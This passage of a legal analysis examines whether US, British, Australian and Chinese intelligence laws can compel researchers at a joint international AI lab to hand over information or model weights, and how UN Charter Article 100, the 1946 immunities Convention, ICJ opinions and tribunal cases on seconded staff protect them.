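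If the lab were abroad, it could itself be a target, because FISA's definition of a "person" includes organizations. The government would then need a provider to serve, and the obvious choice would be the lab's cloud supplier. American cloud companies sell storage and processing to the public, so they fall within even the old definition of a provider. According to anoni.net, Apple's transparency report lists photos, email and device backups among the stored content that a FISA order can require the company to hand over.

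No court has publicly ruled on whether the government can collect model weights in this way. FISA's definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to American defence, security or foreign affairs, and it is not limited to messages, so an agency could plausibly argue that it covers a file of weights in the lab's cloud account. Encryption would be better protection for the lab, because a supplier that stores only encrypted files and has no key cannot hand over readable ones. This works well for storage but less well for training, because chips ordinarily have to process the weights in readable form. Hardware that keeps data encrypted during processing reduces this exposure, provided the lab can trust whoever controls the machines.

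Storing data in an American company's European data centre may not do much to protect it from US authorities. The Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch reports that Germany's interior ministry commissioned an expert opinion on whether US powers apply to foreign providers and to the German subsidiary of a US company that runs its cloud in Germany. Congress settled part of this question for criminal cases with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored.

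The government would find it much harder to impose a directive on a lab abroad that ran its own servers. The one uncertainty is the employee clause, which has no limit of nationality or place. Read literally, it covers an American systems administrator in Geneva whose employer provides email. But Section 702 provides for serving court process in an American judicial district where the provider "may be found", which suggests that Congress had people and companies in the United States in mind. No directive to an American on an international staff abroad is publicly known.

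### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 ceased to be in force as an ordinary statute on 12 June 2026, when an automatic repeal removed it and the rest of Title VII of FISA (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Congress had always given it an expiry date, and after two short extensions in spring 2026, members could not agree on another.

Collection continued because the law lets any order, authorization or directive run until its own expiry date. The surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Providers must still comply, but they can object in court and keep their protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service points to a precedent from 2008, when a company argued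 that the court could no longer enforce a directive because the earlier surveillance law behind it had expired, and the court held that it could.

Renewal of Section 702 was still before Congress in late 2026. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that waiting until 2027 would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who has long sought tighter limits, opposes renewal without major reforms, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups wrote to Congress against using the defence bill for this purpose. The anoni.net round-up of 4 December still treats the section as lapsed, but its account of Congress ends at 18 November.

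Congress's decision on Section 702 could change the lab's position considerably. One bill would renew the law unchanged. Another would narrow the definition of a provider and require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' communications. The narrower definition might exempt the lab's technicians. The warrant requirement would protect only the lab's American staff, and officials could still search for their foreign colleagues' messages without a warrant. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target after March.

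### Orders for a single target

Those separate orders come under Title I of FISA, the original 1978 part of the statute. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the place or line the government wants to watch. An international lab could count as a foreign power, because FISA's definition includes an entity that foreign governments openly acknowledge they direct and control. It is debatable whether the definition would include a lab that the United States helped to run.

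These orders are the clearest case of American law compelling individuals as well as companies. Under the U.S. Code, the court may direct a "landlord, custodian, or other person" to furnish assistance. A judge could therefore order a named individual to let agents into a server room or help them connect equipment, and to keep quiet about it. The order would concern technical help with watching a particular target, so it would not oblige the researcher to write the account of her colleagues' discoveries that the official asked for.

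In a narrower set of cases, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance for up to a year, and direct a communications carrier to help, without a judge's approval. The surveillance must be aimed solely at communications channels that only foreign powers use, or at technical signals from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. It must also be unlikely to pick up Americans' communications. A lab full of American staff would rarely meet these conditions.

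FISA also authorizes physical searches, devices that record whom a person contacts, and demands for business records. The records power once covered "any tangible things", which might have included a lab's files, but that version lapsed in 2020. The current version covers only common carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, so an agency could use it to learn where the researcher had stayed but not to obtain her notebooks.

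### National security letters and Executive Order 12333

A national security letter is a written demand from the FBI, or in some cases another agency, that doesn't need a judge's prior approval. Telephone and internet companies must hand over subscriber details and records of who contacted whom, and banks and credit bureaus must hand over financial records. The FBI can forbid a recipient to reveal the letter, and the recipient can contest both the demand and the gag in court. The letters cannot be used to obtain model weights or the content of messages. But the records they do cover can show debts and frequent calls home, which would be very useful to an agency deciding which member of the lab's staff to approach.

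Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets out what the intelligence agencies may do, especially abroad, where much of their collection falls outside FISA. Unlike the powers described above, it does not oblige private people to help. Agencies operating under it can intercept a signal, recruit a willing source or pay a contractor, but they cannot use it to demand a company's data. In June 2026, a few days before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft a new executive order if necessary to fill the gap. Such an order could have authorized more collection, but it would have been a doubtful basis for compelling a provider to help without a statute behind it.

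Under Executive Order 12333, an intelligence officer may ask an American at the lab for help, and she may refuse. The order also gives a lab in the United States modest protection, because people acting for an intelligence agency may not normally take part in an organization there without telling its officials about the connection. The agency's own procedures, approved by the Attorney General, can permit exceptions.

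### Security clearances and federal jobs

Many of the Americans a joint lab would want to hire have held a security clearance, or work for a national laboratory or federal agency that will expect them back. They are in a less comfortable position than Americans who come from universities.

People who receive a clearance make a lifelong promise not to disclose classified information without authorization. This restricts what the researcher can tell the lab but doesn't require her to report on it. The rules for people who keep their access come closer to requiring that. Under a 2017 directive, they must report foreign travel, approaches by suspected foreign intelligence officers, and continuing close ties with foreign nationals. Someone who works every day with colleagues from a dozen states would have a lot to report. A security officer could reasonably want to know which of those colleagues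 had become friends, and could easily go on to ask what those friends are working on.

An American with a security clearance can refuse to answer investigators' questions, but the usual penalty is losing the clearance. American guidelines treat a refusal to give full and truthful answers as grounds for an unfavourable decision, and they separately list work for a foreign organization as a possible concern. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts seldom review the merits of decisions to revoke one. Losing a clearance can end the career of a scientist whose post at home requires access to classified work, even if nobody alleges that she broke the law. People with access to classified information must also agree to let investigators see their financial and travel records while they have access and for three years afterwards.

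The form of her leave also matters. US law lets federal employees go to an international organization in which the United States participates either on detail or by transfer. An employee on detail remains employed by the home agency, while one who transfers leaves its employment with a right to return. If she were on detail, her manager at home would have an obvious way to give her instructions, and the lab's rules would require her to ignore someone who was still her boss. If she transferred, he would no longer be her boss, though he may still have a say in where she works when she comes back.

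The United States has pressured international staff in other ways, such as loyalty screening of Americans in the 1950s and sanctions on the International Criminal Court, but neither measure required anyone to supply intelligence.

### Spying on the United Nations without the staff's help

A state that cannot compel an international official to give it information may be able to get it by eavesdropping. On 31 January 2003 Frank Koza, an official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to colleagues at GCHQ, its British counterpart, to ask for help. The NSA was stepping up its eavesdropping on members of the UN Security Council before an expected vote on war with Iraq. Koza named Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Bulgaria, Guinea and Pakistan. The NSA wanted to learn how they would vote and what might persuade them.

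Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked the memo, and the *Observer* printed it that March. British prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act and dropped the case in February 2004. The next day, Clare Short, who had been a British minister until the previous May, said she had read transcripts of conversations in the office of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General. The prime minister, Tony Blair, called her irresponsible and would not say whether her claim was true.

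The targets in Koza's memo were national delegates, who are not international civil servants. Short's allegation concerned the head of the Secretariat, so it is more relevant to a lab's staff, but it is less well documented. The spying did not depend on the consent of anyone at the UN in either case. The person in legal danger was a British government employee who objected to it.

In a July 2009 cable, the State Department directed American diplomats in New York and at embassies around the world to gather details about UN officials, including their email addresses, work schedules, credit card numbers and frequent-flyer numbers, and the passwords and encryption keys they used for their communications. When WikiLeaks released the cable in November 2010, the department replied that its diplomats were not spies. The directive was addressed to America's own diplomats and imposed no duty on Americans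 in the Secretariat, although some of them presumably had contact with the diplomats who received it.

These episodes make the lack of a general duty on citizens less reassuring. The United States may have had little need for such a duty when it could listen to a telephone call or ask a diplomat to collect a password. A joint AI lab could be a harder target. If it kept its weights on an isolated network and allowed few people near them, remote collection would be less useful and a cooperative insider more valuable. Good technical security would therefore shift some of the pressure onto the staff.

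### Powers over individuals in Britain and Australia

Like the American system, the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 places its main duties on companies. A minister can issue an interception warrant, normally with the approval of a judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge. Telecommunications operators must then take all reasonably practicable steps to help carry it out, and knowingly failing to do so is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act defines an operator to include anyone who controls a telecommunication system that is even partly in the United Kingdom, which would cover a lab in Cambridge with its own network.

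The Act also lets ministers give operators standing notices, including one that requires them to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied. According to press reports, the government served such a notice on Apple in early 2025 to get access to encrypted backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. The law forbids companies to disclose these notices, so a joint lab might not find out that its supplier had received one.

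An older British statute affects individuals more directly. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, officials who have lawfully obtained encrypted material can require anyone who holds the key to disclose it or make the material readable, if this is necessary for national security, for preventing crime or for the country's economic well-being. In a national security case, refusal is punishable by up to five years in prison. If the police lawfully seized an encrypted laptop that a British researcher had brought home from the lab, they could make this demand of her even though she is not a service provider. They could also make it of a colleague of another nationality who was carrying the laptop through London.

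A 2019 law also lets British border officers question travellers, without prior suspicion, to find out whether they have been involved in hostile activity for another state. Travellers who wilfully refuse to answer commit an offence. The law's purpose is defensive, but an officer asking about a lab that China partly owned could easily go on to ask what the lab does.

Australia has gone further in compelling individuals. Its Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets agencies require communications companies to give technical help. It also lets the Attorney-General, at the request of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), order a specified person to help ASIO get into a computer. That person may be an employee of the computer's owner, or someone who uses the computer and knows how it works. Anyone who disobeys the order faces up to five years in prison. Since 2020 ASIO has also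 been able to obtain warrants that compel people to answer questions about espionage and foreign interference.

China is not the only country that makes individuals help an intelligence service in secret, but its general duty is unusual, at least compared with these three allies. Citizenship alone creates the duty, it applies abroad, and an officer can invoke it without an order that names the person or the task. The Australian and British powers require a specific demand and mostly concern access to a device, key or network. None of these powers would let an official order a scientist in Geneva to write a monthly report on her colleagues.

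These laws, however, set more definite penalties for a plain refusal than China's do. An Australian who defies a computer access order, for example, knows that prison is possible. Because these orders depend more on access and location than on nationality, one could compel a Sydney lab's French systems administrator to help, while an Australian researcher with no special access would have no obligation to the agency.

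## When the two duties collide, which law prevails?

Which law prevails depends on which court decides. An international court would hold the researcher's home state to its treaties, regardless of what the state's intelligence law required of her. A court in her home state would start from national law and might have to punish her for keeping a promise that the state had agreed to respect.

### Why an international court would side with the treaty

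The argument is simplest for a member of the UN's own staff, because Article 100 covers her directly. Her home state has agreed in paragraph 2 not to seek to influence her in her work. If one of its intelligence officers demands an account of what her colleagues are doing, the state will probably argue that its law entitled the officer to ask. That defence fails because Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. China is a party to the Convention. The United States is not, but the same rule exists in customary international law, which also binds states that have not joined the Convention.

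The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, had already taken this view in a case about UN staff. In September 1948 members of Lehi, a Jewish underground group, killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the court whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to a UN agent. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the court held unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses and, by eleven votes to four, that it could also claim for the victim's. The court added that a member state cannot defend against such a claim by arguing that domestic law governs its obligation.

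The opinion also covers claims against the victim's own state. A government does not normally bring a claim for a national against another state that regards the same person as its citizen. The court considered this practice irrelevant to the UN, because the UN's claim rests on the person's status as its agent, not on nationality. The UN could therefore claim against China for harm to a Chinese official, or against the United States for harm to an American one. The court reasoned that agents who had to rely on their own state for protection might lose their independence, contrary to the principle in Article 100. But it refused to treat the bond between the UN and its staff as a form of allegiance. A staff member still has the ordinary duties of a citizen, and the UN protects her only in connection with her work.

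Article 103 of the Charter, which lawyers often cite in this context, provides that members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under "any other international agreement". It therefore ranks the Charter above other treaties but does not mention statutes. Article 103 would help if the home state pleaded an intelligence-sharing agreement with an ally, but if the state pleads its own intelligence law, the relevant rule is Article 27 of the Vienna Convention.

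A joint AI lab would have only part of this protection. The rule against pleading domestic law applies to every treaty, including the lab's, but Article 103 would not give the lab's treaty priority over others. The lab might also be unable to bring claims against states that had not joined. The court allowed the UN to do so because its fifty founding states made up most of the world's states at the time, which gave them the power to create an organization whose legal existence did not depend on recognition by others. Six governments founding a lab would probably not have that power.

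Even a clear win for the organization would not directly change the researcher's position at home. The state would owe the organization reparation and would have to stop the breach, but an international ruling does not repeal a statute or quash a conviction. She also could not bring the case herself. An administrative tribunal can hear her complaint against her employer, but not one against her state. According to the United Nations commentary on Article 100, the International Court of Justice found in a 1987 opinion on a former Soviet secondee that the UN's tribunal had no competence to rule on a member state's actions.

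### How much Article 100(2) forbids

A government might argue more narrowly that the official from home did not interfere with the researcher's work. States promise not to influence staff "in the discharge of their responsibilities", and the official could say that he only asked her what she knew and did not tell her how to train a model or which results to publish.

This defence is weak if he asked for the lab's confidential information, because her responsibilities include keeping it confidential, and a government that asks her to disclose it is asking her to perform them differently. The UN Administrative Tribunal's decision on the staff member who circulated a government's draft proposal supports this view. The tribunal relied on the basic obligations in Article 100 when it upheld his censure, although his offence was acting as an unauthorized channel, not obeying an order about his work.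 If a staff member breaches Article 100 by serving as a government's channel, a government that recruits him as one presumably fails to respect his position.

But Article 100(2) can't plausibly forbid every question a state asks its own national. The police may ask the researcher about a burglary she saw on home leave, and her institute may ask about an experiment she finished before she left. Even an intelligence officer may ask about a neighbour who has no connection with the lab. The state isn't trying to affect her work in any of these cases.

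Requests about colleagues are harder to classify. Suppose the officer asks her which of them is in debt, and she learned the answer at a private dinner. The answer isn't the lab's information in the usual sense, and giving it would not change how she trains models. But the officer probably wants it to recruit the colleague, and by supplying it she would be working for one member state against the staff of an organization that all the members own. Such a request is better read as a breach of the first half of the paragraph, the undertaking to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities. No international court appears to have decided this question.

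A general intelligence law probably does not breach Article 100(2) merely by existing, since a state that has not invoked the law against any staff member has not sought to influence the staff. But the UN has sometimes been stricter. In the 1980s the Secretary-General objected to governments that imposed taxes and fees on their nationals in UN service. He considered some of these measures "designed to invade the salaries of officials" and thought they undermined the officials' independence.

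An organization objecting to electronic eavesdropping would do better to rely on the inviolability of its property and documents than on Article 100(2), because an agency that secretly copies the lab's email is not trying to influence anybody.

### What the 1946 Convention protects

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations sets out that protection in detail and gives effect to Article 105 of the Charter. The General Assembly adopted the Convention in February 1946, and it now has 162 parties. Under its terms, officials are immune from legal process for words spoken or written and for acts performed in their official capacity (United Nations, 1946). The UN's archives, and all documents it owns or holds, are inviolable wherever they are. Its property and assets are immune from search, requisition, confiscation and any other interference, "wherever located and by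 whomsoever held".

That last phrase would matter a great deal to an AI lab with a similar treaty. Model weights may or may not be "documents", but they are certainly assets, and the lab might well keep them on a cloud company's servers. In an October 2025 advisory opinion on Israel's obligations towards the UN, the International Court of Justice read the Convention's protection of property broadly, as a duty on the state not to exercise jurisdiction over the UN's assets or interfere with them (United Nations, 2025). On that reading, a member state would have trouble justifying an order that made a cloud company copy the lab's weights, even though the order was addressed to the company and not to the lab. No court has tested this argument on data in a commercial cloud, and the rule would not protect what the researcher knows.

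Under the Convention, experts on mission, who work for the UN without being its officials, are expressly immune from personal arrest and detention, and their immunity for official words and acts continues after the mission ends. The provision on ordinary officials contains neither rule. Lawyers generally accept that officials also keep their immunity for official acts after they leave the job, because the acts were the organization's. But a lab that copied the Convention word for word could give its visiting experts more explicit protection from arrest than it gives its permanent staff.

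The Secretary-General has both "the right and the duty" to waive an official's immunity when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. A researcher who had copied the weights for her government could expect him to waive any immunity she might have. If she instead faced prosecution for refusing to copy them, she could reasonably expect him to keep her immunity in place, because giving her up would badly harm the organization.

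### Is refusing a demand an official act?

The scientist's immunity covers her refusal only if it was an official act. A prosecutor in her home country would argue that it wasn't, because the intelligence law applied to her as a citizen, the officer approached her over dinner on her own time, and refusing to help her country was not part of her job.

The argument on her side is stronger, at least where the officer wanted the lab's information. The organization's rules forbade her to disclose it, so her post required her to refuse. The 2025 opinion also supports her. The court explained that officials' acts in their official capacity count as acts of the organization itself, and that without this protection officials would be open to outside interference, in direct contravention of Article 100. It would be odd if the immunity protected a memo she wrote for the lab's director but not her refusal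 to give the same memo to a foreign ministry. Her case would be much weaker if she had refused to discuss the neighbour at home, because no lab rule required her to keep silent about that.

A home state cannot settle this question alone. In 1995 Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges, gave a magazine interview about business influence on Malaysian courts. Several companies sued him in Malaysia for defamation. Secretary-General Kofi Annan found that he had spoken in the course of his mission and was therefore immune. Malaysia's foreign minister gave the courts a certificate that omitted this finding, and the judges treated Cumaraswamy's immunity as a question for them to decide at trial.

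The UN took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. In *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), the judges found by fourteen votes to one that the Convention applied to the rapporteur. They held that the Secretary-General's finding of immunity creates a presumption, which national courts can set aside only for the most compelling reasons. They also held that Malaysia's government should have passed the finding on to its courts, and that those courts should have decided on immunity at the outset.

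The researcher should therefore ask the head of her organization, before or soon after she refuses, for a written finding that the refusal was within her functions. But the Malaysian case also shows that such a finding may not reach the judges. It normally goes to them through the defendant's own government, which in her case would be prosecuting her.

The 2025 opinion repeated the presumption and applied the same reasoning to a state that distrusted UN staff. Israel had alleged that employees of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, took part in the attacks of October 2023, and its parliament passed two laws ending cooperation with the agency. Two participants in the proceedings argued that security concerns and doubts about UNRWA's neutrality could justify limits on its immunities. The court accepted that immunity does not cover activities outside the staff's functions, and that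 the UN has a duty to prevent and deal with abuse. But it held that a member state must raise such concerns through the Convention's procedures and may not revoke immunities unilaterally. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion issued on the obligations of Israel*, ten of the eleven judges agreed that Israel must respect the immunities of the UN and its officials. Israel's foreign ministry rejected the opinion.

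A home state that wanted to punish a refusal would probably also call it a security matter. Under the court's ruling, the state would then have to raise it with the organization first. But the ruling concerned the UN's immunities, and the court expressly declined to address those of other organizations.

### Immunity against one's own state: the Mazilu case

Governments have sometimes argued that functional immunity protects international staff only from foreign states. Romania made this argument in the 1980s, in the case most like the researcher's.

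In 1984 the UN Commission on Human Rights elected Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian nominated by his government, to an expert sub-commission. The following year the sub-commission asked him for a report on human rights and youth. When it met in Geneva in August 1987, neither Mazilu nor the report arrived, and Romania's mission wrote that he was in hospital after a heart attack. In letters to the UN, Mazilu wrote that he had been ill, but that he had also had to retire from his government posts and that the authorities were refusing him a travel permit. He also wrote that a special commission from the foreign ministry had asked him in February 1988 to give up the report "voluntarily", and that he had refused. He complained repeatedly of strong pressure on himself and his family.

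The UN invited him again that summer, but its telegrams never reached him and its information centre in Bucharest could not find him. A Romanian diplomat told the Secretariat that the case was an internal matter between a citizen and his government, and that Romania would not allow anyone to visit him. Romania later took the legal position that occasional rapporteurs were not experts on mission. Even if they were, it argued, an expert had no privileges in the country where he permanently lived, and in his country of nationality he had them only for what he said and wrote for the mission.

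The UN's Economic and Social Council asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion in May 1989, and in *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989) the court rejected Romania's argument. It found that the Convention covers experts whether or not they travel, and that its purpose is to secure their independence, which "must be respected by all States including the State of nationality". The court noted that the Convention expressly bars government representatives from relying on their immunities against the state they represent, while the articles on officials and experts contain no such exception. Several states had made reservations about their own nationals, which would have been pointless if the immunities had never applied at home. Mazilu could therefore invoke his immunities against Romania, which had made no such reservation.

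This is the best authority available to a researcher who refuses her own government, but the court never ruled that withholding a travel permit was unlawful. The council had asked only whether the Convention applied to Mazilu, not which immunities he had or whether Romania had violated them.

The court's opinion also came late, on 15 December 1989, after the UN had already published Mazilu's report in July. He had sent it to Geneva in instalments by various routes. Romania called it a "so-called report" and claimed that illness had left him without the intellectual capacity to write one. Romania's government fell a week after the opinion, in a revolution unrelated to the case. Until then, the authorities had been able to isolate him for more than two years without charging him. Immunity from legal process does little to protect someone whose government withholds a travel permit, intercepts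 telegrams and puts pressure on relatives.

### What China and the United States have reserved

The United Nations' official status list for the treaty, *Convention sur les privilèges et immunités des Nations Unies*, records that China acceded on 11 September 1979 with one reservation, a statement by which a state excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for itself. China's reservation concerns Section 30, which sends disputes about the Convention to the International Court of Justice and makes the court's opinion decisive in a dispute between the UN and a member. China made no reservation about its own nationals, so on paper a Chinese member of the UN's staff has the same immunity for official acts in Beijing as in New York.

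China's reservation to Section 30 affects how the UN could enforce that immunity. The United Kingdom told the UN within two months that it did not accept the reservation, just as it had not accepted other states' reservations to that section (United Nations, 1979). Romania had a similar reservation, but the court still gave its opinion on Mazilu because the council had asked under the UN's general power to seek legal advice, not under Section 30. The court did not decide how the reservation would have affected a request under that section. The UN could take the same route in a dispute with China, but the opinion would not bind China. Another United Nations treaty record shows that China made the same kind of reservation to the agreement on the immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it might well want one in a lab's treaty too.

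When the United States acceded to the Convention on 29 April 1970, it entered reservations that denied its citizens and permanent residents two benefits, exemption from tax and immunity from "national service obligations" (United Nations, 1970). The American delegate had reserved his position on the two paragraphs granting these benefits while states were drafting the Convention in 1946, according to a United Nations committee report. The United States also kept the right to remove foreign staff who abuse their residence by activities outside their official capacity, if the Secretary of State approves after consulting the Secretary-General. It made no reservation about immunity for official acts, so an American on the UN's staff has that immunity at home as well.

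A Chinese official can therefore argue that a duty to help an intelligence service is a "national service obligation", from which the Convention exempts Chinese officials but not Americans. The argument is unlikely to succeed, since the phrase usually refers to military call-up.

A later agreement can also remove the immunity from national service. In 1987 the country hosting the UN's commission for western Asia wanted to conscript one of its own nationals who worked for the commission. The Convention exempted him, but the commission's agreement with the host country made an exception for that country's nationals. The UN's Legal Counsel had some doubts, but concluded that the later and more specific exception probably prevailed and that the UN had no legal ground to oppose the call-up. A lab could lose protection for part of its staff through a similar clause in the agreement with its host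 state.

### How an American court would rank the two duties

The US Constitution makes both treaties and federal statutes part of the "supreme Law of the Land". The two have equal rank, so if they cannot be reconciled, courts apply whichever came later. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts can enforce a treaty only if Congress has passed a law to implement it or the treaty is self-executing, meaning that it takes effect as domestic law without further legislation. A federal appeals court held in *Brzak v. United Nations* (2010) that the 1946 Convention is self-executing. Article 100(2) of the Charter is less likely to be self-executing, since it is a promise about how governments will behave and gives no one an immunity to plead in court.

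The principle that the later law prevails seems to work against a lab's staff. The United States joined the Convention in 1970, and Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 and widened it in 2024. The section also begins "Notwithstanding any other provision of law". But American judges try hard to avoid finding that Congress has broken a treaty. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in the United States, including its observer mission to the UN. That law also applied notwithstanding any law to the contrary. A federal judge in New York nevertheless ruled in 1988 that it did not apply to the mission. Congress had not said that the law applied notwithstanding any treaty, and closing the mission would have violated the US agreement with the UN on its headquarters.

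A lab's lawyers could use the same reasoning against a surveillance directive, though with less confidence. The ruling in the PLO case still left the statute applying to other offices, but a surveillance court might think that Congress wrote Section 702 precisely to reach foreign organizations.

Functional immunity fits the American system of compulsion fairly well. The government enforces its directives through court orders and contempt, which are ordinary legal process. A technician who refused a directive because the lab's rules forbade access to its servers could plead that the refusal was an official act. China's intelligence agencies have less need of legal process. The immunity arguably would not cover a recommendation that a staff member's institute discipline her, or a delay in renewing her passport.

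If the lab had no treaty of its own on immunities, it would depend on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. The Act covers organizations that the United States has joined under a treaty or an Act of Congress and that the President has designated by executive order. The President can limit or withdraw their immunities. The Act makes their archives inviolable, protects their property from search and confiscation, and gives their employees immunity for official acts within their functions. The organizations receive the same immunity from suit and judicial process "as is enjoyed by foreign governments".

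The Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), by seven votes to one, that the Act's immunity follows the law on foreign governments as it changes. Farmers and fishermen from Gujarat had sued the corporation, which belongs to the World Bank Group, over damage they attributed to a coal-fired power plant it had helped to finance. The corporation claimed the nearly absolute immunity that foreign governments enjoyed in 1945. Since 1976, however, a statute has allowed suits against foreign governments over commercial activities connected with the United States.

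A lab that sold access to its models would therefore risk lawsuits from which the UN is immune. It could also hardly use its immunity from process to resist surveillance, an issue *Jam* did not address. That immunity would be only as good as a foreign government's, and foreign governments are the most obvious targets of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Whatever immunity they have has never prevented American agencies from watching them. The lab would have to rely instead on the separate protection for archives and property in the International Organizations Immunities Act. A founding treaty could give it more. The Supreme Court noted in *Jam* that organizations can obtain wider immunity through their own charters, and a survey of American immunity law by the Congressional Research Service (2005) likewise points out that other instruments may govern a particular case.

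### How a Chinese court would rank them

China's constitution does not specify whether treaties or statutes prevail when they conflict. Some statutes settle the question for their own subject matter. Under the Civil Procedure Law, for example, China's treaties prevail over the law's conflicting provisions, except where China has made a reservation. The National Intelligence Law has no such clause.

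One Chinese law does give the 1946 Convention some effect. The National People's Congress' *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Diplomatic Privileges and Immunities* (1986) leave the treatment of UN offices in China, and of UN officials who come to the country temporarily, to the conventions China has joined. Where a treaty differs from the regulations, the treaty prevails. A Chinese UN official visiting Beijing could argue that she has come temporarily and that the Convention's immunity protects her there. Her opponents could answer that the regulations were meant for foreigners, or that a citizen on home leave is not a temporary visitor. The regulations mention only the UN and its specialized agencies, so staff of a joint lab would need a separate agreement with China.

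The intelligence agencies could cite China's newer Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023. It commits the state to carrying out its treaties but requires that their application not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. The law does not release China from its international obligations, because a state cannot use its own statutes to excuse breaching them. Inside China, however, it gives an official a respectable reason to put an intelligence demand ahead of the Convention.

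In China, the issue might never reach a judge. Chinese courts cannot set aside a national statute, and the law on suits against the government excludes state acts in defence and foreign affairs. A researcher whom the state security organs detained for 15 days could try to challenge the detention, but the court could decline to hear her, and she would have served the 15 days either way. She would depend mostly on whether the foreign ministry thought it worth avoiding a quarrel with the organization, whereas an American court would at least have to explain why the treaty did not protect her.

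### Spying for the home state is not an official act

Host states have had much less difficulty with staff who agreed to work for their home state's intelligence services. In March 1949 the FBI arrested Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer who worked for the UN Secretariat in New York, together with Judith Coplon, a US Justice Department analyst who was carrying extracts from secret files. Gubitchev claimed diplomatic immunity because he had entered the country as an official of the Soviet foreign ministry. The United States had not yet joined the 1946 Convention, so his protection as a UN employee came from the Immunities Act, which covers only acts within an employee's functions. The federal court in New York held that he had no diplomatic status and that the alleged espionage was not part of his UN job. A jury convicted him in 1950, and the judge suspended his 15-year sentence on condition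 that he leave the country.

The Convention did apply by the time of the next well-known case. In May 1978 the FBI arrested Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, two Soviet employees of the Secretariat, as they collected secrets about anti-submarine warfare in New Jersey. Their source, an American naval officer, had been working with the FBI. A third man, Vladimir Zinyakin, was with them and apparently on the same errand, but he was an attaché at the Soviet mission to the UN, so he had diplomatic immunity and went home. In *United States v. Enger* (1978) the court refused to dismiss the charges against Enger and Chernyayev, because spying is not among the functions of a UN employee.

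These rulings support a researcher who refuses to supply secrets to her home state. If supplying them falls outside an international employee's functions, it is hard to see how that state could treat her refusal as a purely private act. Compliance is not necessarily the safer course, because a researcher who copied the weights would have no immunity in the host state and could not rely on her home state's law as a defence in the courts there.

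She would then need her government to rescue her. The Soviet Union rescued Enger and Chernyayev, whom the court had sentenced to 50 years each, by exchanging five Soviet dissidents for them in April 1979.

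## Does being seconded weaken the duty to refuse?

Secondment does not weaken the duty to refuse. A seconded official signs the same oath as a career official and must refuse the same requests. But her home government controls the job she will return to and usually has a say in whether she can stay longer, so it can punish a refusal without charging her with a crime.

Some governments have preferred to have all their nationals on international staffs seconded. In 1986 every Soviet national in the UN Secretariat had a fixed-term contract, compared with 18.5 per cent of French nationals, 16.4 per cent of Americans and 14 per cent of Britons. Schwebel (1987), an American judge at the International Court of Justice, cited these figures in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* and doubted that a state could insist on seconding all its nationals from government service and still keep its promise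 in Article 100(2) not to influence them. A group of government experts had just proposed that no more than half of any state's nationals on the staff should have fixed-term contracts.

Hammarskjöld had raised the same worry in his 1961 lecture. He said that an official on loan for a year or two is in a different position psychologically, and perhaps politically, from one who does not expect to work for his government again. In 1945, the commission that prepared the UN's first session had concluded that nobody could expect officials "fully to subordinate the special interests of their countries" if their future depended on national administrations. Hammarskjöld still wanted some secondees for their technical and diplomatic skills, but he thought they should make up no more than about a third of the staff. A joint AI lab that borrowed most of its researchers would be well over that limit.

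### What counts as a secondment

Tribunals have mostly faced this problem when a contract ends. A government withholds its consent to an extension, the organization lets the official go, and the official complains that the organization took orders from a member state. The outcome depends partly on whether the official was really on secondment.

The legal test comes from a dispute that involved no government. The UN had lent a staff member named Higgins to the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), a shipping agency, until 30 June 1964, but IMCO's head ended the loan thirteen months early. IMCO had never given Higgins a letter of appointment, and it argued that either organization, or both together, could change the dates without his consent.

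The UN Administrative Tribunal rejected this in *Higgins* (1964). According to a summary by the United Nations (1964), the tribunal held that a secondment has three parties: the releasing organization, the receiving organization and the staff member. The staff member must agree to the period and terms at the outset, and to any later change. If he does not agree, the receiving organization must follow its ordinary procedure for ending a contract early. IMCO, the receiving organization, had not heard Higgins's side before it ended his secondment early. The tribunal awarded him money because the secondment would have expired by the time of the judgment.

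*Higgins* also supplied the definition of secondment that later cases use. A seconded person works away from the original employer but has the right to return at the end, and keeps the right to promotion and retirement benefits there. A government has therefore not legally seconded someone who has no job to return to, even if the letter of appointment says it has.

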